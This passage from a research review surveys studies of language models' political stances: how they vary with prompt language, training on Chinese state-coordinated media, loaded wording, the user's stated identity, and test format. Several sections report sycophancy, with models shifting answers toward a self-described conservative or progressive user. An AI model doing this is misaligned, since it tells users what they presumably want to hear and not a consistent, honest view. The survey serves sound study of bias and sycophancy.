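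The researchers also tried presenting an opposing argument, presenting arguments for both sides and reversing the question. There were only two issues on which no prompt changed any model's stance. Every model answered that Palestinians are oppressed and that the 2017 blockade of Qatar by four Arab states was unjustified. The Qatar question could not show whether answers differ between the two sides' languages, because both sides speak Arabic.

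DeepSeek, a Chinese model, took the Chinese government's side on all five questions about China, even in English. No prompt changed its stance on four of them, including Tibet and the South China Sea, though two of the methods changed its stance on Xinjiang. Most of the other models took the opposite side on most of these questions, so a model's stance seems to depend on its developer as well as the language.

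### Language and developer on US and Chinese issues

Lim and Röttger compared the two influences directly. They grouped about 13,400 news articles by subject and chose 30 issues about the United States and 30 about China. They asked two American and two Chinese models to write letters, reports, plots for novels and other texts about each issue. Each model received 36,000 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each text as favourable, neutral or unfavourable to the issue, and its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels.

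Most of the texts were neutral. The following figures are the percentage of favourable texts minus the percentage of unfavourable ones, calculated from the published results:

| Model | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +11.6 | +19.0 | −22.2 | +13.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | +3.1 | +8.0 | −27.8 | −10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −5.5 | −13.6 | −18.0 | +23.2 |
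| Qwen 3 | −5.8 | −16.1 | −14.3 | +28.2 |

On Chinese issues, all four models wrote more favourably in Chinese, and three of them switched from unfavourable to favourable overall. The changes were much smaller on American issues, where the two Chinese models became more critical in Chinese and the two American models became slightly more favourable.

The scores for American issues are hard to interpret as attitudes to the United States. One of the issues is the growing cooperation of China and Russia against the United States, and a text that welcomes it counts as favourable. This issue is among the five on which GPT-4o-mini's texts differed most between the two languages, so the model's higher score in Chinese does not necessarily mean that its Chinese texts are more pro-American.

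Lim and Röttger therefore also compared the mix of labels issue by issue. On average, the mix differed somewhat more by prompt language than by the developer's country. The differences between languages were clearest on Xi Jinping's approach to governance, China's handling of COVID-19 and its push for technological self-reliance. On Xi's governance, GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly neutral texts in English, but its most common stance in Chinese was supportive. The developer's country mattered more for American influence in Latin America, US economic policy and the US response to natural disasters. These comparisons don't establish causes, because models from different countries also differ in their training data and in many other ways.

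Such uneven effects look like issue-specific shifts, but a common shift could also produce them if the issues had unequal weights. If writing in Chinese moved a model along an axis from an American to a Chinese point of view, texts about Xi Jinping should change a lot and texts about American hurricanes hardly at all. Without estimates of the weights, the results fit either explanation.

Chinese prompts may also make answers more positive in general. All four models produced a higher share of wholly favourable texts in Chinese on both sets of issues. In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2025) asked eight models 39 questions about the leaders of 197 countries and scored the answers from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable). All eight models rated authoritarian leaders more favourably in Mandarin than in English, by an average of 0.17 points. But ratings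 of democratic leaders also rose, by an average of 0.10 points. More than half of the increase for authoritarian leaders could therefore be a general rise in approval, regardless of how a country is governed.

### An experiment in which language hardly mattered

In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) collected 109 historical events on which two of four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, China and the Soviet Union) took different views. They gave four models a neutral description of each event and both national viewpoints. The models had to choose one viewpoint, or answer that both were equally correct or that both were wrong. In English, GPT-4o-mini chose the American viewpoint on about 80% of the events that involved the United States and China.

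Translating the prompts into Russian, French and Chinese changed the answers only marginally. Telling the models to answer as a "Chinese patriot" changed them much more, and all four then chose the Chinese viewpoint on more than 90% of the US–China events. The models could evidently identify the Chinese position, but a prompt in Chinese was not enough to make them adopt it.

The choice of model is unlikely to explain the conflict with the other experiments, because Lim and Röttger, and Alali and colleagues, also tested GPT-4o-mini. The task is a better explanation. Salnikov and colleagues put both viewpoints in the prompt, so the model did not have to supply arguments from what it had learned in each language. A forced choice also hides changes in how strongly a model favors one side. Chupilkin's 25-point gap between Russian and Ukrainian would have disappeared if the models had only been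 able to name a side, since they would have named Ukraine in both languages. Salnikov and colleagues also had only 14 events involving the United States and China, so small effects of language would have been difficult to detect.

### From training text to answers

Most of these researchers suspect that the differences come from the training text. Waight, Yang and colleagues tested that explanation in six studies, five of them on China (*State media control influences large language models*, 2026). They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the Chinese government and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call this material state-coordinated media.

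They first searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared so many five-word sequences with the state-coordinated articles that copying was likely. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was about the same among documents that mentioned football or the weather, but it was between 3% and 24% among those that mentioned political leaders and institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who filtered out those sites would still keep most of the matching documents.

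OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of state-coordinated media in the models' output. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of such media and checked whether the models completed them almost exactly. The models did so for between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The models were therefore very probably trained on this material, but that alone does not mean it changed their political answers.

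To see whether it could, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. One version received scripted news, another received unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics from the same period, and a third received ordinary Chinese web text. All versions then had the same training in English to follow instructions. GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 questions about China with those of a version that had no added Chinese text.

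After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Unscripted news and ordinary web text had weaker effects in the same direction. For example, the original model and the version trained on ordinary web text both answered in Chinese that China is an autocracy, while the version trained on scripted news answered that it is a democracy.

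The added text also changed answers in other languages, most in traditional Chinese and Japanese, whose writing systems overlap most with simplified Chinese, and less in English. Text in one language therefore mainly affects answers in that language and in languages with similar writing systems. If commercial models learn in the same way, they should describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

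Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to Chinese prompts with its answers to the English equivalents, after the researchers had translated them into the same language. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions the figure was 52.8%, no different from chance, so a general tendency to be more positive in Chinese cannot explain the result. When language models judged the answers instead, the figures for questions about China ranged from 68.8% with Claude Sonnet to 88.2% with Claude Opus. The pattern also appeared with questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party.

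Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the main tests on newer models and found the same difference between Chinese and English in all of them. But DeepSeek V4 Pro was strongly favourable to China in English too, so prompting in English does not always remove a pro-government lean.

### What the training experiment proves

Waight and colleagues show a causal effect only in the experiment with Llama 2, where they controlled the text. Training that model on added state-scripted news made its answers about the Chinese government more favourable, and had a larger effect than training it on other Chinese text. They obtained the same result with Llama 3.1. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect because text seen late in training influences models more strongly, a caution the researchers repeat in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. Commercial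 developers also use a much larger mix of text and do much more post-training.

The evidence on commercial models is correlational. Their training data contain state-coordinated text, and their answers differ between languages as we would expect if that text influenced them, but nobody outside the companies can retrain the models without it to check. Training on ordinary Chinese web pages also made Llama 2 more favourable to the government, and censorship removes criticism from the web without adding scripted articles. Developers may also train models differently in different languages, or a model may use the language to guess who is asking and adapt to that person's presumed views.

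The sixth study extends the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its main language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the answers about its government tended to be in its own language compared with English. In a similar test of current models across 38 countries, Messing found a correlation of −0.89. Countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, including wealth and the amount of text in their languages. The researchers did rule out one alternative explanation, that these languages produce more positive answers in general, because the pattern disappeared when they asked about the United States and China in the same languages.

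The causal evidence is even weaker for the war in Ukraine. Chupilkin suggests that Russian and Ukrainian information campaigns have spread into other languages and then into training data, but did not trace any of the campaigns' claims in that data. Even without a campaign, ordinary writing by people who think well of Russia would produce the same correlation with public opinion.

If training text is the cause, differences between the Chinese and English text about Xi Jinping would be enough to change a model's answers about him, even if the model had no political outlook. Its answers on subjects that state media ignore should hardly change with the language. However, prompting several commercial models in Chinese also made their answers about Russia and North Korea more favourable to those governments, which suggests a broader effect. Answers about Britain and the United States showed no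 clear pattern. Chinese media may write favourably about Russia and North Korea, in which case the models learned about each country separately. Researchers could test this by training Llama on scripted articles that mention neither country and then asking it about both. If those answers also became more favourable, the articles would have changed something more general than what the model had learned about China.

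## Do wording, test format and the apparent asker change a model's stance?

Differences in training text can explain why a model describes Xi Jinping more favourably in Chinese than in English, but they explain much less when the prompt stays in one language and only the wording, answer format or description of the user changes. Such changes are common in ordinary use, because people who speak the same language use different political vocabulary and tell chatbots different things about themselves.

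Even a rewording with no political content can change answers. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model the 62 Political Compass statements, introducing each with ten nearly identical questions in turn. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Such changes in wording led GPT-3.5 to contradict itself on 23 statements and Mistral on 14. Both models stayed on the left-libertarian side under every wording, but one change moved GPT-3.5's economic score from −1.5 to −3.2.

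### Politically loaded words

Wording that has political meaning might change a model's stance in a predictable direction. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested this with matched pairs of prompts. One pair is about whether the United Kingdom should give military assistance to Ukraine. The first version refers to "the Ukrainian government" and "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the second to "the Kiev regime" and "Russia's special military operation". The two versions are otherwise identical.

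The researchers used five such pairs for each of 23 combinations of a topic and a country, such as gun control in the United States. Ten models answered each prompt five times in two formats, a rating on a five-point agreement scale and a written answer of up to 50 words. Three language models scored the written answers on the same scale. In both formats, all ten models moved towards the side whose vocabulary the prompt used, by 0.74 points on average.

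The researchers counted a reversal when a model's answers to the two versions fell on opposite sides of the neutral midpoint. Reversals were more common in open-weight models, which anyone can download, than in closed ones:

| | Multiple choice | Written answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

The average for the closed models combines very different rates. GPT-6 Luna reversed on 20.9% of the multiple-choice pairs, about as often as the open-weight models, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each reversed on at most 0.9%.

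Some reversals may be the kind of instability that Röttger and colleagues found with politically meaningless rewordings. The reversal rate counts changes in either direction, so it cannot distinguish this instability from a consistent shift towards the expected side. The average shifts are better evidence, because random instability would not favour the expected side in all ten models.

However, the swapped terms slightly change the statement's meaning. "Unprovoked" blames Russia for the war, and "regime" suggests that the Ukrainian government is illegitimate. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that such terms carry assumptions, and treat these as part of the political signal they are testing. A well-informed respondent with a settled view would know that both versions are about arming Ukraine, and in conversation could support the aid while objecting to the word "regime". The agreement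 scale doesn't let respondents make that distinction. A model that supports Ukraine might disagree with the second statement because of its wording, and the scoring would count it as opposing the aid.

This would help explain why reversals were less than half as common in written answers. But written answers can also be more balanced, and an answer scored as neutral cannot be part of a reversal. The rate for written answers also depends on which of the three judges scored them, ranging from 7.8% to 20.5% for the open-weight models.

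Loaded terms can also get into questions that researchers intend as neutral. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, compared two sets of neutral prompts on six topics. One set inserted fixed phrases, such as "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine", into templates. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the other set to resemble real users' messages. On a scale from −2 to +2, GPT 5.4 mini's answers were on average 0.48 points from neutral with the templates and 0.07 with the more natural requests. The gap was widest on climate change and the war in Ukraine, where Chalkidis thinks the model treated the fixed phrases as taking a side. The natural requests may have their own slant, since a language model wrote them. Still, a researcher who used only the templates would have reported a much stronger lean for the same model.

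Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found larger shifts, of 1.14 points on average, when they built political claims into the prompts. These shifts are weaker evidence of a change in stance, because the two versions make different claims. One is that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in public benefits, and the other is that immigration depresses wages and takes jobs from Americans. A respondent can consistently accept both. In the written format, the model is asked how the claim is true, so it may support the claim simply because it is answering the question.

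### Who seems to be asking

A loaded term can also be a clue about the user, since people who write "the Kiev regime" tend to have particular views on the war. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it adapts its answers to the views or identity it attributes to the user. Post-training may encourage sycophancy because it often rewards answers that human raters prefer, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

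In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) kept the questions fixed and changed only what the user said about themselves. They used three sets of questions: the Political Compass, a 25-question political quiz from the US pollster Pew Research Center, and 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys of American adults. They collected 30,990 responses from six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. Pew's data show how each party's supporters answered the survey questions, so the researchers could work out which group a model's answer was closer to.

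All six models leaned left on all three tests when the prompt gave no information about the user. Törnberg and Schimmel then repeated the two shorter tests and the 500 survey questions that divide the parties most, adding an opening such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question". For the 30 most divisive questions, they also asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear. The table gives the range across the six models for the 500 questions and the average for the 30.

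| Stated identity of the user | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats | Questions on which the model thought the user wanted the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative opening lowered the share of answers closer to Democrats by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. On the Political Compass, it moved every model except GPT-4o from the left half of the scale to the right half. The large majority of survey answers moved to the right, so this looks much more like a common shift than most language effects do. That is partly because the researchers had chosen questions that divide the parties, and answers to such questions depend heavily on left–right position.

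Törnberg and Schimmel found that the conservative opening moved the models' answers towards those of Republicans eight times as far as the progressive opening moved them towards those of Democrats. Much of this difference may arise because, without an opening, the models were already closer to Democrats on about 74% of the questions. The progressive opening could therefore raise that share by at most 26 percentage points, while the conservative one could lower it by up to 74. Going by the midpoints of the ranges in the table, each opening produced about 60% of the possible change.

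Törnberg and Schimmel also discuss this ceiling, noting that the models furthest to the left without an opening moved furthest to the right with a conservative opening (a correlation of 0.80 across the six models). They see this as a sign of accommodation, because a model with a firm left-wing ideology should resist a conservative cue. But a model that starts further left also has further to move to reach the same conservative answer, so the correlation would appear in any group of models that can all give conservative answers when they have a reason to.

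The opening is also ambiguous, since a model could take it as a request to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel found a weaker version of the same asymmetry with wordings that leave less room for that reading, in which the user claimed to work for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, or the progressive Center for American Progress. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues put short user biographies before survey questions, giving race, gender, age, education and political ideology. Liberal and conservative users received answers 0.61 to 1.48 points apart on the five-point scale, depending on the model. The other characteristics had very little effect.

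If models adapt to users who identify themselves, they might also adapt to whoever they imagine is giving them an anonymous questionnaire. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe that person, 94% of the descriptions were of a researcher, pollster or academic. In 75% of cases, the models also expected this person to want the Democratic answer. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that standard tests of political bias partly measure how models accommodate an imagined researcher who expects left-leaning answers.

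Some of their other results count against this explanation. The models rated the imagined asker's ideology at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the midpoint, so they may have named the Democratic option as the expected answer because they considered it the right one. More importantly, when the user claimed to be an ordinary American, a student or a retiree, the average answer moved away from Democrats by at most 0.035 on a distance scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. If an imagined researcher caused most of the left-wing lean, claiming to be a retiree should have removed more of it. An anonymous questionnaire therefore seems to be a fair guide to the answers users receive when they don't reveal their politics, but it is a poor guide to the answers a self-described conservative receives.

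Accommodation may also consist of more than one tendency. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 13 models neutral news reports on 450 policy disputes and asked them to comment. Some prompts described the user's political type, and others included an opinion on the report without indicating who held it. A panel of three models, two of which were also among the 13, scored the comments from −10 (left) to +10 (right). Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, scored 15.8 points further right when the user was described as right-wing than when the user was described as left-wing. Yet when the prompt included only an opinion, Kimi tended to move away from it, by 5.2 points on the same measure. Llama 3.3 responded more to opinion than to identity, with gaps of 10.3 and 4.6 points. Across all 13 models, those that responded most to identity tended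 to respond least to opinions, with a rank correlation of −0.76.

Studies also disagree about which direction models move in more easily. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues compared their loaded prompts with ordinary survey questions. Wording and claims from the side they labelled "pro", generally the side models favoured when talking to liberal users, moved answers by 0.74 points, compared with 0.23 for those from the other side. Chalkidis similarly found that GPT 5.4 mini mostly followed prompts slanted towards its own lean and stayed near neutral on the others. Both patterns are the opposite of what Törnberg and Schimmel found. A ceiling effect cannot explain them, because it would limit movement towards the side a model already favours. One possible explanation is that a declared identity leads models to adopt a viewpoint, while a slanted question presents a claim they can dispute.

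### Questionnaires and real votes

Most of these experiments, like the tests of language, rely heavily on questionnaires. Röttger and colleagues first criticized forced-choice tests, which require a model to pick one of the listed answers. They found 12 earlier studies that used the Political Compass on language models, ten of which had forced the models to choose. Without an instruction to choose, the four OpenAI models they tested gave only one usable answer between them. In a sample of unusable answers from all ten of their models, 63% presented arguments for both sides. They argue that if a model picks a side only when forced to, researchers should not treat that side as the model's own political view.

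They then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral to write texts such as blog posts that took a clear position on each statement. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test and mostly disagreed in its writing. No statement changed in the other direction.

Röttger and colleagues describe these changes as a move to the right on economic issues and towards libertarian positions on social ones. A greater readiness to disagree could explain much of the social shift. Agreement counts as authoritarian on 31 of the 43 social statements, so if changes from agreement to disagreement were spread evenly across those 43 statements, about 72% of them would look libertarian. The actual figures were 69% for Mistral and 85% for GPT-3.5, each based on only 13 statements.

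*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass as a consistent basis for comparing many models, citing earlier evidence that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. That evidence does not show that they lean the same way on other kinds of political decisions. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler therefore compared a questionnaire with real referendums.

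Smartvote is a questionnaire that matches Swiss voters with candidates. Barmettler asked 66 models its 75 policy questions in German and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of the Swiss parliament. The models generally agreed most with left-wing parties and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

Nine leading models were then asked to vote Yes or No in 48 national referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. They read the official information texts in German, French, Italian and Romansh. The main analysis used a short German summary of each proposal. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98% of these prompts, which left eight models.

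The left-wing pattern on the questionnaire did not appear in the referendums. On the questionnaire, the eight models had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party. In the referendums, they agreed with the Centre's voting recommendations 22 points more often than with the Social Democrats'. Most of the models now agreed most with the Centre or the centre-right Liberals, but Claude was closest to the centrist Green Liberals in both tests.

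Grok 4.20 voted No on 45 of the 48 proposals (94%) and Mistral Large on 40 (83%). The political direction of the proposal made little difference. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals for progressive change and 94% of those for conservative change, while Mistral rejected 78% and 88%.

A habit of voting No is neither left-wing nor right-wing, because it produces right-wing answers to progressive proposals and left-wing answers to conservative ones. It can still change which parties a model agrees with. The left-wing parties recommended Yes more often, so a model that became more cautious about every concrete proposal would seem to move away from them even if its politics hadn't changed. Barmettler considers this the most useful explanation for the shift to the centre. It fits Grok and Mistral well. The other six models voted Yes about half the time, so it fits them only if they had been more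 inclined to say Yes on Smartvote.

Memorisation could also have contributed, as the models may have seen the referendum results in their training data. GPT-5.4 matched the popular vote on 98% of the referendums. If parties near the centre are usually on the winning side, a model that reproduces the results will look centrist. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with the popular vote on referendums held after a model's release, but there were few of these. Llama, for example, matched 75% of the results before its release and 62.5% of the eight after it.

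The two tests also cover different policies, so some of the shift may come from the choice of issues rather than the change from a questionnaire to a vote. Giving the models the same proposals in both formats would separate these effects.

Even Mistral's tendency to vote No depended partly on the language. It voted Yes on 17% of the proposals in German and 38% in Italian. It gave the same answer in all four languages on only 50% of the proposals, compared with 98% for GPT-5.4.

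Yes-or-no questions can also distort experiments on context. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) gave models such questions after a few examples with left-wing or right-wing answers. The examples shifted the models' answers, especially in larger and newer models, whereas general instructions to take a left-wing or right-wing position mostly had little effect. But when the researchers reversed the questions so that Yes became the conservative answer, most models shifted in unexpected ways, which an experiment with only one version of the questions would have missed. The researchers suspect that the models had partly been responding to a familiar type of questionnaire.

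### General beliefs and specific positions

Some answers are much harder to change. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (*Worldviews in Large Language Models*, 2026) gave eight models two questionnaires from psychology. One uses 18 statements to measure very general beliefs, such as whether the world is good, safe and interesting. The other has 42 questions with 119 possible positions on more specific matters, including human nature, authority and people's relationship with nature. Before asking the questions, they told the model in one sentence that it was an AI agent, a philosopher, a tax accountant or a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes.

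The AI agent and philosopher identities did not affect the models' general beliefs, and the tax accountant and tax evader identities had only small effects. The identities changed more positions on the second questionnaire, where the tax evader identity changed the most. The tax accountant identity, for example, made the models more favourable to hierarchical authority, and both tax identities made them more inclined to put humans above the rest of nature.

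Part of this contrast may come from how the questionnaires are scored. Each general belief is an average over at least five statements, so a change in one answer has little effect on it, while each of the 119 positions is scored separately. The identities also have little to do with whether the world is good or safe, and none of them is openly political. A conservative or socialist identity would be a harder test of whether general beliefs stay stable when political stances change.

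The models' general beliefs also changed when Lopez-Sola and colleagues replaced the single sentence with 171 words on mindfulness, the interconnection of all things and care for others. The models then rated the world as safer and more alive. The longer prompt also shifted more than half of their specific positions.

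## How consistent is one model from one political issue to the next?

A model may give liberal answers on one issue and conservative answers on another, even when the language, wording and apparent asker stay the same. Aldahoul and colleagues tested for this by asking 43 models many questions about American politics in English.

In the 2026 version of their paper, the researchers asked each model to vote on 1,221 bills and resolutions as a member of the House of Representatives, decide 1,749 cases as a Supreme Court justice, and answer 46 policy questions as a voter. They compared the models with 1,327 members of Congress, 16 justices, and 60,000 respondents to the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a national survey. They used these people's votes and answers to estimate ideal points, which are positions on a political dimension inferred from who tends to vote or answer alike.

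The assigned role affected the answers only moderately. For the 33 models that usually took a side, the researchers varied the prompt and measured agreement with the original answers by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for chance-level agreement. The average was 0.77 when they reworded the voter prompt, 0.72 when they removed the role, and 0.62 when they asked the model to answer "as an LLM".

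### Beside politicians, judges and voters

Compared with members of Congress, the models looked moderate, since most fell between the two parties on the main left–right dimension. Every model was to the left of the moderate conservative justices John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. Compared with voters, every model was on the Democratic side, and GPT-4o and several others were further left than the average strong Democrat. The most conservative models in this comparison, such as Claude 4.6 Sonnet, were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

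Part of this difference comes from the comparison group. In the published figures, a typical member of Congress votes with their party's majority about 95% of the time, whereas even strong partisans among voters give only about 81% of their answers on one side. A respondent who gave 82% liberal answers would therefore look like a strong Democrat among voters but fall between the parties in Congress.

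The questions also differ in how clearly they divide liberals from conservatives. A survey question about banning assault rifles has obvious liberal and conservative sides, but the description of a bill or a court case often does not. Aldahoul and colleagues suggest this is why the models' votes on bills and cases followed party lines less closely. A model that votes without recognising the political sides will end up near the middle, much as random answers do on the Political Compass.

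Some models' rankings also depended on the comparison. GLM 5 Turbo, a Chinese model, was among the most conservative models when compared with Congress and among the most liberal when compared with voters. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, was among the most liberal when compared with Congress, but among the most Republican by a simpler count of its agreement with each party in one recent Congress. When the researchers shuffled the order of "Yay", "Nay" and "Abstain" for that Congress, the model's votes agreed with each other only at chance level, so neither ranking is much evidence of its politics.

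### Liberal on health care, conservative on policing

The researchers also scored the survey answers separately for each issue. On the scale below, 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican.

| Issue | Median voter | GPT-4o | Mistral Large | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 0.39 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Guns | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.06 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
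| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.00 | −0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | −0.34 | −0.34 | 0.70 | −0.34 |
| Climate | 0.14 | −0.26 | −0.26 | 0.37 | −0.02 |
| Policing | 0.43 | −0.52 | 0.84 | 0.44 | −0.18 |
| Spending | 0.25 | −0.24 | −0.05 | −0.24 | −0.24 |

GPT-4o was at or to the left of the average strong Democrat on all of these issues. Mistral Large was less consistent. It was liberal on health care, immigration and abortion but close to strong Republicans on policing. Claude and Grok were conservative on guns.

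Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the models appear moderate because their strong positions offset each other. This description fits some models better than others. On the voter survey, about half of the positions across all models and issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, but only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. Most models were therefore liberal with some exceptions, and few had strong positions on both sides that cancelled out.

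Being "more liberal than the average strong Democrat" on an issue is less extreme than it sounds. Many strong Democrats give an occasional conservative answer, so anyone who answers every question on the issue liberally will be to the left of the average. Many individual strong Democrats must be to the left of it too.

The scores for single issues are also coarse, because each is based on only four to eight questions. Of the 39 models scored by issue, 32 had the same health care score, which suggests they gave the same answers to the four questions on that issue. On immigration, which also had four questions, most models scored either 0.00 or 0.50, so the two groups may differ by a single answer.

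A second set of questions from the 2024 survey gives some idea of which exceptions are stable. Claude 4.6 Sonnet remained conservative on guns, scoring 0.99 on a combined measure of guns and policing, but its abortion score fell from 0.70 to −0.21. Mistral Large scored −0.28 on the combined measure, so its conservative position on policing did not clearly reappear. The questions differed between the two surveys, and combining guns with policing could hide a position on either one.

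### Offsetting positions in conversation

Grok is a clearer case of positions that offset each other. Aldahoul and colleagues took 883 political questions that real users had asked ChatGPT, gave them to five newer models, and had three other models label the answers. Grok 4.1 Fast's answers were 20.4% liberal and 13.4% conservative, a difference of about 7 percentage points. The difference was nearly the same for the original ChatGPT answers, about 6 points, but only 12.8% of them were liberal and 6.5% conservative. The rest were neutral.

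Grok leaned conservative on war and surveillance and liberal on criminal justice and economics. However, about a third of its conservative answers came from prompts about alternate histories involving Nazis, and those answers are doubtful evidence of a conservative outlook. The three judges also agreed only modestly, with an average kappa of 0.38.

*PoliticsBench* found a similar spread in Grok with a different method. Over 20 role-played scenarios, Grok averaged −7.8 on a scale from −100 to +100, which was not significantly different from zero, but its standard deviation was 30.8, nearly four times that of most other models. A model can vary this much between issues and still be stable on each one. In tests by Alali and colleagues, Grok-3-mini kept its stances more consistently than any of the other eight models when the prompt changed.

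Survey scores may not predict what a model does in conversation. In an experiment with 1,523 Americans, Aldahoul and colleagues chose models with especially liberal or conservative scores on guns, immigration, policing or taxes. Participants discussed a proposal on the topic with one of these models for three minutes. When the prompt didn't tell the model to argue for a side, 50% of conversations ended on the side its survey answers had indicated, about what chance would produce if every conversation ended on one side or the other. These conversations had no detectable effect on participants' opinions. When the prompt did tell the model to argue for a side, 60% of conversations ended on the assigned side, and the effect on opinions was 10.6 percentage points larger.

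### What the inconsistency index measures

To measure how mixed a respondent's survey answers were, Aldahoul and colleagues coded every conservative answer as +1 and every liberal answer as −1, and calculated the variance. With this coding, the variance depends only on the average answer m, or equivalently on p, the share of answers on the respondent's more common side:

variance = 1 − m² = 4p(1 − p)

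The variance is 0 when all answers are on one side and 1 when they are evenly split. The published values convert as follows:

| Respondents | Variance | Answers on the more common side |
|---|---|---|
| Average model | 0.60 | 82% |
| Strong partisans | 0.61 | 81% |
| Weak partisans | 0.75 | 75% |
| Median voter | 0.79 | 73% |

On 46 questions, the average model gives about 38 answers on one side and 8 on the other. The median voter differs from it by only about four answers. The paper's introduction calls the models inconsistent, like the median voter, but the figures support its results section, which calls them consistent, like strong partisans.

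A model can be this consistent overall and still hold opposite positions on particular issues, because different distributions of answers can have the same variance. A model that answers the survey's eight policing questions conservatively and everything else liberally has a variance of 0.57, with a sharp exception on policing much like Mistral Large's. A model that gives one conservative answer on each of the eight issues has the same variance but is mildly liberal on all of them.

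A respondent with orderly views can also have a high variance. Suppose a survey lists gun-control proposals from mildest to strictest, and a voter supports every proposal up to a certain point and opposes every stricter one. If that point is halfway down the list, half of the voter's answers are liberal and half are conservative, and the variance is 1. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would get about the same result. The index therefore measures how far a respondent is from an even split, and a coherent moderate gets the same score as an incoherent one.

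As a check, the researchers used a second measure, which they took from an item response model. This kind of model estimates a respondent's position θ together with each question's difficulty and weight. They used 1 divided by the standard error of θ, and treated higher values as a sign of inconsistency. In the version they fitted, the precision that the questions provide at a given position is

information = sum over questions of a_i² × P_i × (1 − P_i)

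where a_i is the weight of question i and P_i is the probability that someone at that position answers it conservatively. The respondent's actual answers do not appear in the formula. They matter only through the estimated position, so two people at the same position who answered the same questions get the same standard error, even if one of them gave a much stranger combination of answers.

The second measure is also a measure of position, because the survey is most precise for people near the middle, as the researchers note. This is why the median voter scored about 5.6 and strong partisans about 4.5. The paper describes the models with the lowest values as "well-located", although a low value means a large standard error.

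A better test would estimate a model's position from some of its answers and check how well that position predicts the others, as Smolin and Wilder did for beliefs about facts. This would distinguish a coherent moderate from a respondent who answered at random.

Aldahoul and colleagues coded each answer on bills and court cases by which party's majority, or which party's appointees, the model matched. By the same conversion, the typical variance of 0.99 on court cases means a split of 55 to 45 between the two sides. On bills the variance was 0.66, or a split of about 79 to 21, which is close to the models' consistency on the survey. They describe the models as about evenly split on both tasks, but that is right only for court cases. A habit of voting Yes could produce some of the imbalance on bills, since the party that controls the chamber mostly decides which bills come to a vote.

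The survey scores also don't show whether one underlying outlook produces a model's answers. The researchers derived the left–right axis using principal component analysis, which finds the combination of answers that accounts for the most variation. They included 60,000 voters and only 41 models, so it is in effect the voters' axis. It accounts for 32% of the variation in the answers. Every model gets a position on it, even if its own answers follow a different pattern. GPT-4o's score therefore shows only that its answers resemble those of liberal Americans.

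### Does post-training make positions more coherent?

Aldahoul and colleagues also gave the survey to the base and post-trained versions of three models. They ran it five times with each order of the answer options and kept the most common answer to each question. Two base models were near the political centre, while the Llama base model was already between weak and strong Democrats. All three post-trained versions were close to strong Democrats. The variance also fell, and the researchers suggest that post-training organises a model's positions into a more coherent profile.

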